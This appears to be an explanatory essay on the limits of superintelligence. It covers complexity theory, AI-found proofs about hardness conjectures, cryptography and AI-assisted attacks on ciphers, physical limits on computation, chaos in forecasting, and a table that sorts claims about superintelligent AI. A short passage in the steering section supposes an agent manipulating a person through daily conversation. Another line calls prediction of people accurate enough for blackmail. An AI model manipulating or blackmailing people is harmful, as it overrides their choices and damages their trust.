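
This is Turing's proof about the halting problem with a time limit added. The limit makes the problem computable, but no program can solve it much faster than Deadline does.

The same argument shows that some problems require exponential time to solve. One is deciding whether a given program stops within t steps. Running the program gives the answer, but if t has 30 digits, this can take up to 10^30 steps. Shortcuts exist for many programs, but none can work for all of them.

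### Chess on a large board

Chess is a more familiar example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein considered chess on boards of any size, with one king on each side and as many other pieces as the board has room for. They left out the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. They showed how to translate, in polynomial time, any yes-or-no question that a program can answer in exponential time into a chess position where White can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". A program that could tell in polynomial time whether White can force a win from any such position could therefore answer all those questions in polynomial time, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

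The proof does not apply to chess on an ordinary 64-square board, which has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions by John Tromp's estimate. A finite table could list the right move in each. Programmers have produced such tables for positions with up to seven pieces, leaving out castling. In one of these positions, forcing checkmate takes 549 moves. An agent with unlimited time could complete the table for all 32 pieces.

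The proof also covers only methods that are right about every position. Chess programs have been able to beat world champions since 1997, even though they don't play perfectly.

A worst-case bound means that every correct method is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up, so even a perfect method might be fast most of the time. The positions in Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof, for example, are elaborate constructions that nobody would reach by playing. But Michael Rabin proved in 1960 that for some computable problems, every program is slow on all but finitely many inputs. Rabin's problems are also artificial, so neither result is much of a guide to the problems that people want to solve.

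Experience is the best guide to tasks that are possible but need too much computation, and it has been encouraging. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem too hard for their computers unless they look for one. He compares this to trying to teach his daughter to handle a skid in a snowy car park, where the anti-lock brakes simply stopped the car.

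### P versus NP

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of someone at Meta who wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is much faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try.

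P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

Tens of thousands of problems in NP are known to be NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Examples include colouring a map with three colours and finding a group of mutual friends of a given size, if the size is part of the input. The best-studied is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true.

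The time hierarchy theorem implies that P is smaller than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP lies somewhere between the two, so the theorem does not settle whether P equals NP. A simple diagonal argument cannot show that they differ either. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that would make P and NP the same for all programs that consult it, and another that would make them different. The proof about Deadline still works if every program may consult the same oracle, whichever one it is. A similar proof that P differs from NP would therefore work with both of these oracles, but its conclusion is false for the first.

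Fortnow points out that whether P equals NP may matter less in practice than people expect. P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. SAT solvers, for example, often succeed on engineering formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. They guess a value for a variable, work out the consequences, and after each contradiction add a condition that stops them from repeating the mistake.

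A basic SAT solver would take far too long to refute a formula stating that 50 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 49 holes. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution, the type of reasoning these solvers use, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas, though a child can do it by counting. His theorem limits only resolution, so it doesn't constrain an agent that uses another method. But if P differs from NP, no method is fast on every formula.

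### How the assumptions fared in 2026

Because they could prove so few limits outright, complexity theorists assumed some and worked out what followed. In 2016 Fortnow defended this practice in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. That held for ten years. Then AI systems settled several of them within two months:

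| Conjecture | What it stated | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Telling whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | SAT takes exponential time even for very simple formulas | False |
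| Unique Games Conjecture | A certain approximation problem is as hard as anything in NP | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | A certain sum takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | True |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems are much harder to solve than to check | Open |

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published the first two refutations on 5 October. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the work on a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the work to be halved.

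These refutations matter more for the results that researchers had derived from the assumptions. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed in 2015 that finding the smallest number of edits that turn one text of length n into another takes about n² steps, unless a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That form is false, so their theorem no longer gives a reason to think n² is the best possible, although a much faster method may still not exist.

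OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with 371 other mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, explains that for many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that improving slightly on the best known approximations is as hard as finding the exact answer. If P differs from NP, an agent can't solve every case of these problems quickly, even if it accepts slightly worse answers.

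### A fast algorithm that no machine could use

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that each mention at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. For 300 variables, that is still about 5 × 10^62 steps, far too many to carry out. Later methods lowered the base further, but the hypothesis was that no method could bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

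An internal Claude model refuted this on 16 October without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The "o(n)" in the title stands for a quantity that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar proof. Cook quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali, in which one can choose any positive number ε and get a method that takes at most

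C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn)

steps for a formula with n variables and m conditions. If ε is 0.01 and n is 300, the last factor is only 8. The catch is that C and c depend on ε, and can be enormous when ε is small. The total is still more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that the version of the method that achieves the main bound in OpenAI's paper tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the method to save any work.

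Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the technique SAT solvers already use. He may be right about this algorithm, but Szeider's figure depends on the particular choices in OpenAI's paper and doesn't limit what later methods could achieve.

### New limits and a new method

VP ≠ VNP is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. A two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so the determinant takes polynomially many operations. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent takes more than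 polynomially many.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this on 23 November. Both proofs end with a diagonal argument. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's gives the higher minimum, which is e^(c(ln n)^(4/3)) operations for an n-by-n table, where c is some positive constant. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If c were 1, it would overtake n^10 only when n passed about 10^434. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so the number actually needed could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

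The next day OpenAI proved a more exact limit. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that takes about n^2.81, and others gradually reduced the exponent. Many theorists were confident that it could get arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI had reached 9/4 in October, and it has now proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Unlike a hardness assumption, which a cleverer agent could overturn, this theorem limits every agent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the existence of a proof even more shocking than the answer, since he had not expected proving this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

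AI has also found methods for problems where nobody knew whether one existed. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums, such as deciding how much of each kind of bread to make with a fixed supply of flour and oven time. The fast methods known before 2026 needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits. On 24 November OpenAI released a "strongly polynomial" method, whose number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The researcher Sophie Huiberts counted finding such a method among the two big open problems in optimisation.

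### Whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near

Aaronson used to be 97% confident that P differs from NP. He lowered this to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. On 25 November he added that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was close.

Fortnow also believes that P differs from NP, but on 3 December he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient program fails, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on a trip to the moon.

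A commenter on Fortnow's post replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it, though the proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. OpenAI's theorem about matrices also rules out every possible method, but those methods can only do arithmetic with the matrix entries. A program can do anything with the bits of its input, so P versus NP may well be much harder. Fortnow had written a month earlier that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he makes one exception, for P versus NP.

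A proof that P differs from NP would do little to limit what AI can do in practice. If P equalled NP and we had a fast algorithm for NP problems, we could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI systems have begun to find such proofs without that algorithm. Fortnow asks what people would still need P = NP for, apart from breaking codes.

### A code that no intelligence can break

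One kind of code would remain secure even then. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a three-letter answer, and they have already met and agreed on three random numbers from 0 to 25. She moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the corresponding number of places, going back to A after Z. If the numbers are 5, 20 and 11, YES becomes DYD. Bob reverses the shifts to read it.

An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try all 26³ = 17,576 possible keys. One key turns DYD into YES. Another (16, 24 and 5) turns it into NAY, and every other string of three letters also has exactly one key that produces it. All the keys were equally likely, so seeing DYD gives the eavesdropper no reason to favour one message over another. In symbols, the probability of the coded text c given the message m is 1/17,576 for every m, and by Bayes' rule

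P(m | c) = P(m).

In 1949, Claude Shannon published a proof that the one-time pad has perfect secrecy. The proof doesn't depend on how hard any problem is, so it holds against both a superintelligence and a mind with a halting oracle. Shannon also proved that any code with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

The proof applies only if Alice and Bob choose the key at random, keep it secret and never use it again. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read some of the messages. An intelligent adversary might find it easiest to steal the key. The eavesdropper also learns how long the message is, and may be able to guess the message without the coded text if Bob asked a question to which Alice always says yes. The pad doesn't prevent tampering either. An eavesdropper who knows that Alice wrote YES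 can work out the key and replace DYD with SUJ, which Bob will read as NAY.

### Codes that rest on an assumption

People who shop online have not met the shopkeeper to exchange random numbers. They use public-key codes, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of a private key can unlock it. RSA, which dates from 1978, works like this on a toy scale:

1. Bob chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, N = 33, along with the number e = 3.
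2. He calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and picks the private key d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.
3. To send the number 4, Alice calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
4. Bob calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find d the same way Bob did. Real keys commonly have an N of 617 digits, and no published method can factor such a number on existing computers in a reasonable time. An agent with unlimited time could try every possible factor. Such an agent could break any public-key code, because a public key always contains enough information to check a guess at the private key.

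A fast method that showed P equals NP would break all these codes. But a proof that P differs from NP would not prove them safe, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, and a code needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key. Factoring may be easy even if P differs from NP, since nobody has shown that it is NP-complete.

A large quantum computer could factor N in polynomial time using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one big enough. As a precaution, the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" codes based on other problems. The best known, ML-KEM, depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Like factoring on ordinary computers, this problem is assumed to be hard but has not been proven to be.

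### What AI has done to codes so far

Zhang reports that in July 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted improvements to attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack compromised a system in use.

In November Anthropic shared a more worrying result about lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, described it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices in roughly n^(log n) steps, far fewer than exponential. But the saving appears as n grows, and ML-KEM keeps n fixed at 256 and gains security by other means. Against ML-KEM's smallest version, the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer, but they are still far beyond practical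 reach. The panel expects somebody to improve the new attack soon, though it is unclear whether any improvement will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on the main lattice-based schemes for ordinary computers.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results, but they are withholding the methods. Johnson (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected codes or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

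People have confidence in a hardness assumption mostly because capable people have tried to refute it and failed. Failed attempts by AI systems can now add to that confidence, but only if others hear about them, and CIRG has asked the companies to publish which codes their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Some messages need to stay secret for decades. The US National Security Agency warned, in an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A message that Alice sends today with a public-key code therefore has to withstand every method that anyone discovers for as long as its contents matter.

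## Limits from physics and chaos

An attacker who finds no flaw in a code can still try every key, but physics limits how many keys they can try. Physics also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. These limits don't follow from logic, so we can be only as confident in each limit as we are in the physics behind it.

### Erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

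k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so some trace of whether the bit was 0 or 1 has to survive. If the trace is no longer in the computer's memory, it is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Operations that lose no information, such as swapping 0 and 1, can in principle be done without producing heat, because they can be reversed. An "and" operation must produce some heat because it loses information: an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

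Physicists argued about Landauer's principle for decades. Experiments with tiny particles in fluid and with nanomagnets have since confirmed it, according to *Information Is Not Physical* (2026). *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) estimates that modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy, so the principle does not yet constrain engineers much.

### Speed and storage

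In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Margolus and Levitin later proved, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/4E to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. In a long series of such changes, each takes at least h/2E on average, so adding a joule of energy to a computer adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. Lloyd applied the h/4E limit to all the energy in a one-kilogram computer and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, about four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total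 rate.

These figures assume that each step of a computation takes the machine to a distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer for which this is false. Its state is spread over many stages of the computation, so it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however many steps it takes. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make Lloyd's figure less secure than the theorem behind it.

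Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on storage in 1981. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that such a computer could in fact store only about 2 × 10^31, and to do even that it would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

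Bekenstein's argument involved a black hole, but *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) traces the bound to quantum mechanics and special relativity, which are both very well tested. Horacio Casini has proved a version of the bound, but his proof has to define information by comparison with empty space. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) points out that the result does not perfectly match Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy.

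Genewein and colleagues warn that limits like these rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Trying every possible encryption key is a rare exception, because the number of keys is large enough for the limits to matter.

### Trying every key

Suppose that a code has a 256-bit key, and that the attacker's machine erases just one bit for each key it tries.

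1. There are 2^256 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77.
2. At 300 kelvin, each erasure costs at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.
3. Trying them all therefore takes about 3.3 × 10^56 joules.
4. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so this is some 3 × 10^22 years of its output, or about two trillion times the age of the universe.

The arithmetic is right, but other machines could do much better:

| Machine | Energy to search 2^256 keys (joules) | Time the Sun takes to give off that much |
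|---|---|---|
| Erases one bit per key at 300 kelvin | 3.3 × 10^56 | 3 × 10^22 years |
| The same machine at 2.7 kelvin | 3 × 10^54 | 2.5 × 10^20 years |
| Reversible, but erases one bit per trillion keys to correct errors, at 300 kelvin | 3.3 × 10^44 | 28 billion years |
| Quantum search that erases one bit per step at 300 kelvin | 8 × 10^17 | 2 billionths of a second |

Cooling helps least, because the minimum energy needed falls only in proportion to the temperature, and empty space is at about 2.7 kelvin. Refrigerating the machine below the temperature of its surroundings saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much as the machine saves. An attacker could also wait for the universe to get colder. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a being in a universe that kept cooling could do infinitely many computations with a finite store of energy, by hibernating between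 periods of thought. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, which probably stops its temperature from falling all the way towards zero.

Reversible computing is a more serious objection. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing anything. Such a computer would test a key, record whether it worked, and then run the test backwards to restore its memory. Landauer's bound then sets no minimum energy for the search. In practice the machine would make errors, and Lloyd notes that correcting errors means erasing bits. The search would also take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer about 7 × 10^18 years at one operation per key. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need 36 seconds, but it would have to work while its matter exploded, and it may be impossible to build.

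Quantum search makes the largest difference. Lov Grover published a method in 1996 that would find the key in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, and other researchers have proved that no quantum method limited to testing keys can do much better. Energy would then hardly be an obstacle, but a quantum computer taking a billion steps a second would still need nearly 10^22 years. A million such computers working together would be only a thousand times faster.

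The energy argument therefore rules out this search for ordinary computers, but not for every machine physics allows. It also applies only if the attacker has to search, and a flaw in the code could make searching unnecessary.

### Why forecasts run out

Laplace's demon knew the exact position of everything. A physical forecaster has to start from measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is about δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Solving for t gives

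t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

A forecast's range grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty error-doubling times, since 2^20 is about a million. If errors double every day, that adds about twenty days, and the next twenty require another millionfold improvement.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the growth of small errors to argue that some forecasts are beyond any intelligence. They define a superintelligence as an agent with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey physics. The uncertainty principle prevents it from measuring the position and motion of every particle exactly, so the initial error δ is never zero. An error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to a metre in 33 doublings. If errors double every second,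 nobody can forecast the details much more than half a minute ahead.

This argument seems right for any agent that learns about the world by measuring it, if quantum mechanics is correct. How much it matters varies enormously from case to case. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain amplifies atomic events enough to have this effect. The same uncertainty applies to Aaronson's suggestion about freebits.

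### Weather models and the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

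In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that the limit might be absolute. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and infinitely many improvements might add only a few days in total. If Lorenz was right, the formula above overestimates how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because λ rises as δ shrinks.

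Later estimates of the limit are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts may extend useful skill to about 23 days.

AI models have not reached these limits, although they now outperform the best physics-based models on many standard measures and need far less computation. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which learned from about 40 years of weather records, gives useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days. An earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, but it assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, so it does not apply to neural networks, which use a different method.

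These AI weather models lack the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this helps to explain their accuracy. The training data leave out small, fast events, so a model learns their average effect on large weather systems without tracking them. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time, instead of 24, shows error growth more like the real atmosphere's, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified artificial atmosphere, where models trained on every detail forecast large-scale features about seven times less accurately than models trained on coarse data.

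Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They took records of the weather at the start of a forecast and adjusted them until GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, reproduced the weather that followed. With the best adjustments, the results were useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill at 33 days.

This shows much less than it seems to, because finding the adjustments required knowing up to 32 days of future weather. In another test, Vonich and Hakim used only the first 14 days to make the adjustments, and the forecasts stayed better than unadjusted ones until about day 30. But someone who has already seen 14 days of weather could start an ordinary forecast on day 14 and might do about as well. The adjustments also helped Pangu-Weather much less than GraphCast, so they were partly compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim say they cannot yet find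 such starting conditions in real time. Their results give reason to doubt that the limit is exactly two weeks, but nobody has beaten it with a real forecast of daily weather.

### Averages and climates

According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), error growth limits detailed forecasts of daily weather for every model, but some slower patterns remain predictable beyond 14 days. Similarly, nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on 3 July 2040, but the city will probably be warmer that month than in the previous January.

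*S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes an AI model that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model performs about as well as the leading physics-based system, from the European weather centre ECMWF, and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often forecast the statistics of a chaotic system when it can't forecast the details, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But statistical forecasts don't always work, because some chaotic systems can settle into quite different long-run patterns depending on how they start, and in others the averages change unpredictably.

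### Steering without forecasting

An agent that can intervene may not need a long forecast. A child can balance a broom upright on one hand for a minute, though nobody could predict at the start which way it would be tipping ten seconds later. The child watches the broom and corrects each small error before it grows.

The same formula explains why controlling a chaotic system is so much easier than forecasting it. Suppose errors double every second. To forecast twenty seconds ahead, an agent must start with measurements about a million times more precise than the forecast has to be, which takes twenty extra bits about each quantity. To keep the system on course, the agent only has to halve the error every second, which it can do indefinitely with about one new bit a second. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system in a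 regular pattern, and experimenters soon did this with a vibrating magnetic ribbon.

This weakens the suggestion that unpredictable people would be hard to manipulate. Someone who talks to Bob every day needs to know only roughly how he will take the next remark, not what he will think next year, and can adjust if the guess is wrong. Chaos protects Bob better against an agent that gets only one chance, such as one that tries to change his career ten years from now with a single letter.

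Steering also requires enough force, applied often enough. A hurricane is too powerful for anyone to push off course. In principle a tiny push weeks earlier might divert it, but to choose the right push an agent would need a forecast that chaos makes impossible. The agent may do better to make the outcome matter less, as people do when they book a marquee for a wedding a year away because they can't forecast the weather.

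## Sorting claims about superintelligent AI

Whether an arbitrarily capable agent could do something often depends on details that people leave out when they claim that it could. Five questions usually bring out these details, and it saves time to ask them in this order:

1. Is the description consistent? No agent can make a shapeless cube, so there is no need to ask how clever the agent is.
2. Could any agent do it, and could this one? An oracle can answer halting questions that no program can answer in general, and perhaps only Plato can make Plato's decisions.
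3. Does the task call for one method that works in every case, or for the answer to one case? Turing ruled out a method that works for every program, but somebody may still find out whether the Goldbach search stops.
4. Does the agent's answer affect the outcome? If it does, there may be no correct answer to give.
5. Is the obstacle proved, conjectured or physical? AI systems refuted several conjectured limits in the autumn of 2026, and new physics could remove a physical one. A proved limit will stand, but only where the assumptions of the proof hold.

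The table below applies these questions to ten things that a superintelligence might supposedly do.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether any program is safe | Impossible for a program | A judge that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, though a cautious one can still approve many particular programs. |
| Prove every mathematical truth | Impossible from any axioms that a program can list | If such axioms are consistent, some truths of arithmetic do not follow from them. |
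| State its next decision before making it | Possible only if it will stick to what it states | An agent that can still do the opposite after reading its own forecast has no guarantee that the forecast is right. |
| Publish a market forecast that always comes true | Impossible in some markets | If the price jumps when the forecast passes a certain level, there may be no forecast that the price would match. |
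| Foresee every human choice | Unknown | Nobody knows whether people's choices follow from facts that an agent could learn in time. |
| Break every cipher | Impossible | The coded text of a one-time pad gives away nothing about the message except its length. |
| Forecast a given day's weather two years ahead | Almost certainly impossible for a physical agent | Small errors of measurement grow too fast, if present physics is right. |
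| Beat perfect play | Contradictory, unless the game starts in the agent's favour | A perfect player never loses from a position that it is possible to hold. |
| Guarantee its own soundness | Impossible by proof from its own axioms | A consistent system that can do arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, though other evidence for it may be very good. |
| Cure ageing | No known obstacle in principle | No theorem or law of physics forbids it, but nobody knows how to do it. |

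### How the wording changes the verdict

Several of these verdicts would change if we worded the claim slightly differently. For example, no AI can break every cipher, because a correctly used one-time pad is unbreakable, but few people use one-time pads. If the claim were instead about breaking every public-key code, it would be true of an agent with unlimited time, and whether it holds for a physical machine would depend on unproved hardness assumptions.

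The claim about mathematical truth depends on what counts as a proof. An oracle that could identify every truth of arithmetic could take them all as axioms, giving each a one-line proof. But no program could check which statements were axioms, so such a proof would convince only people who already trusted the oracle.

An agent with enough money can change how a market reacts to its forecasts. Suppose it announces that a currency will trade at $1.50, and offers to buy or sell any amount at that price. The forecast will come true for as long as the agent's reserves last. Central banks do this when they fix an exchange rate, and it doesn't always work. In September 1992 the Bank of England spent billions of pounds' worth of reserves trying to hold the pound above an agreed minimum, and failed. An agent can also make its forecast so vague that it is hard to get wrong, for instance by announcing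 that the price of oil will be above zero. (In April 2020 the price of one American oil contract fell below zero.)

Defiance, chaos in the brain and libertarian freedom could each make a prediction of a person's choice fail. None of them prevents an agent from predicting most people correctly most of the time, which is accurate enough for advertising or blackmail.

"Perfect play" in a game such as noughts and crosses means never making a move that gives up a win or a draw. Either player can force at least a draw, so a child who has learned the game can draw every game against a superintelligence. In chess, too, either one side can force a win from the starting position or both sides can force at least a draw. Most experts expect that it is a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no agent can beat a perfect player from that position, but an agent can still beat every player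 who has ever lived, because none of them was perfect.

### What DeepMind's table leaves open

The Google DeepMind report on superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues has a table of six kinds of limit: physics, complexity theory, logic, real time, physical manipulation and ignorance. Real time is a limit because an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately has to be run, however long it takes. Physical manipulation is limited because building things takes time, energy and materials, and because some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space with finite energy. Ignorance is a limit because measurements are incomplete and imprecise, which restricts both prediction and control.

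Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits rarely settle particular cases, such as whether an AI could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. They are right, and this makes the table much less useful in practice. The limits mostly concern extremes, such as the greatest possible amount of computation in a kilogram of matter, and a task like curing ageing probably comes nowhere near them.

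Sometimes describing a task more exactly shows that one of the limits applies. Restoring biodiversity may be very difficult but possible if it means having as many species as before. But to bring back the same species, an agent would need to know what they were like, and some probably died out without leaving usable DNA or any record.

"Curing ageing" also needs a more exact description, because people sometimes confuse it with living for ever. If people stopped ageing but still had a one in 2,000 chance each year of dying from an accident or an infection, they would live for another 2,000 years on average, and all would eventually die. Living for ever would require an energy supply that never ran out, and present physics gives little reason to expect one.

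The second law of thermodynamics does not make ageing inevitable, although people sometimes object that it does. The law requires disorder to increase in an isolated system, but a living body takes in food and gives off heat and waste, so it can repair itself while disorder increases elsewhere. Some species of hydra, a small freshwater animal, show no sign of ageing in laboratories. This shows that physics allows living things that hardly age, though it does not prove that a human body could do the same.

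Real time is the limit most likely to matter here. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, perhaps ten times faster. But finding out whether a treatment keeps 60-year-olds healthy until they are 90 takes 30 years, however clever the researcher is. An agent could save time by testing treatments on animals that live only a few years, or by finding a blood test that predicts the result early. It would then need evidence that the animal results or the blood test reliably predicted long-term health in people. The time needed for testing could delay a cure considerably but does not rule one out.

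### A survey of impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than 40 results that they thought important for AI and sorted them by mechanism. Their deduction category includes the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice. The intractability category covers tasks that need too much computation, and the induction category covers the difficulty of choosing among the many theories that fit a finite amount of data.

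Another of their mechanisms, indistinguishability, applies when different causes produce the same data. If an agent can observe only that two numbers add up to ten, greater intelligence will not help it tell whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. An agent that could also observe one of the numbers could work out the other, so this limit depends on what the agent can observe.

The remaining category is trade-offs. It includes a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950 about voting rules that turn each voter's ranking of the candidates into a ranking for the whole group. Suppose we want a rule with these properties:

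- It always produces a ranking, whatever the voters prefer.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
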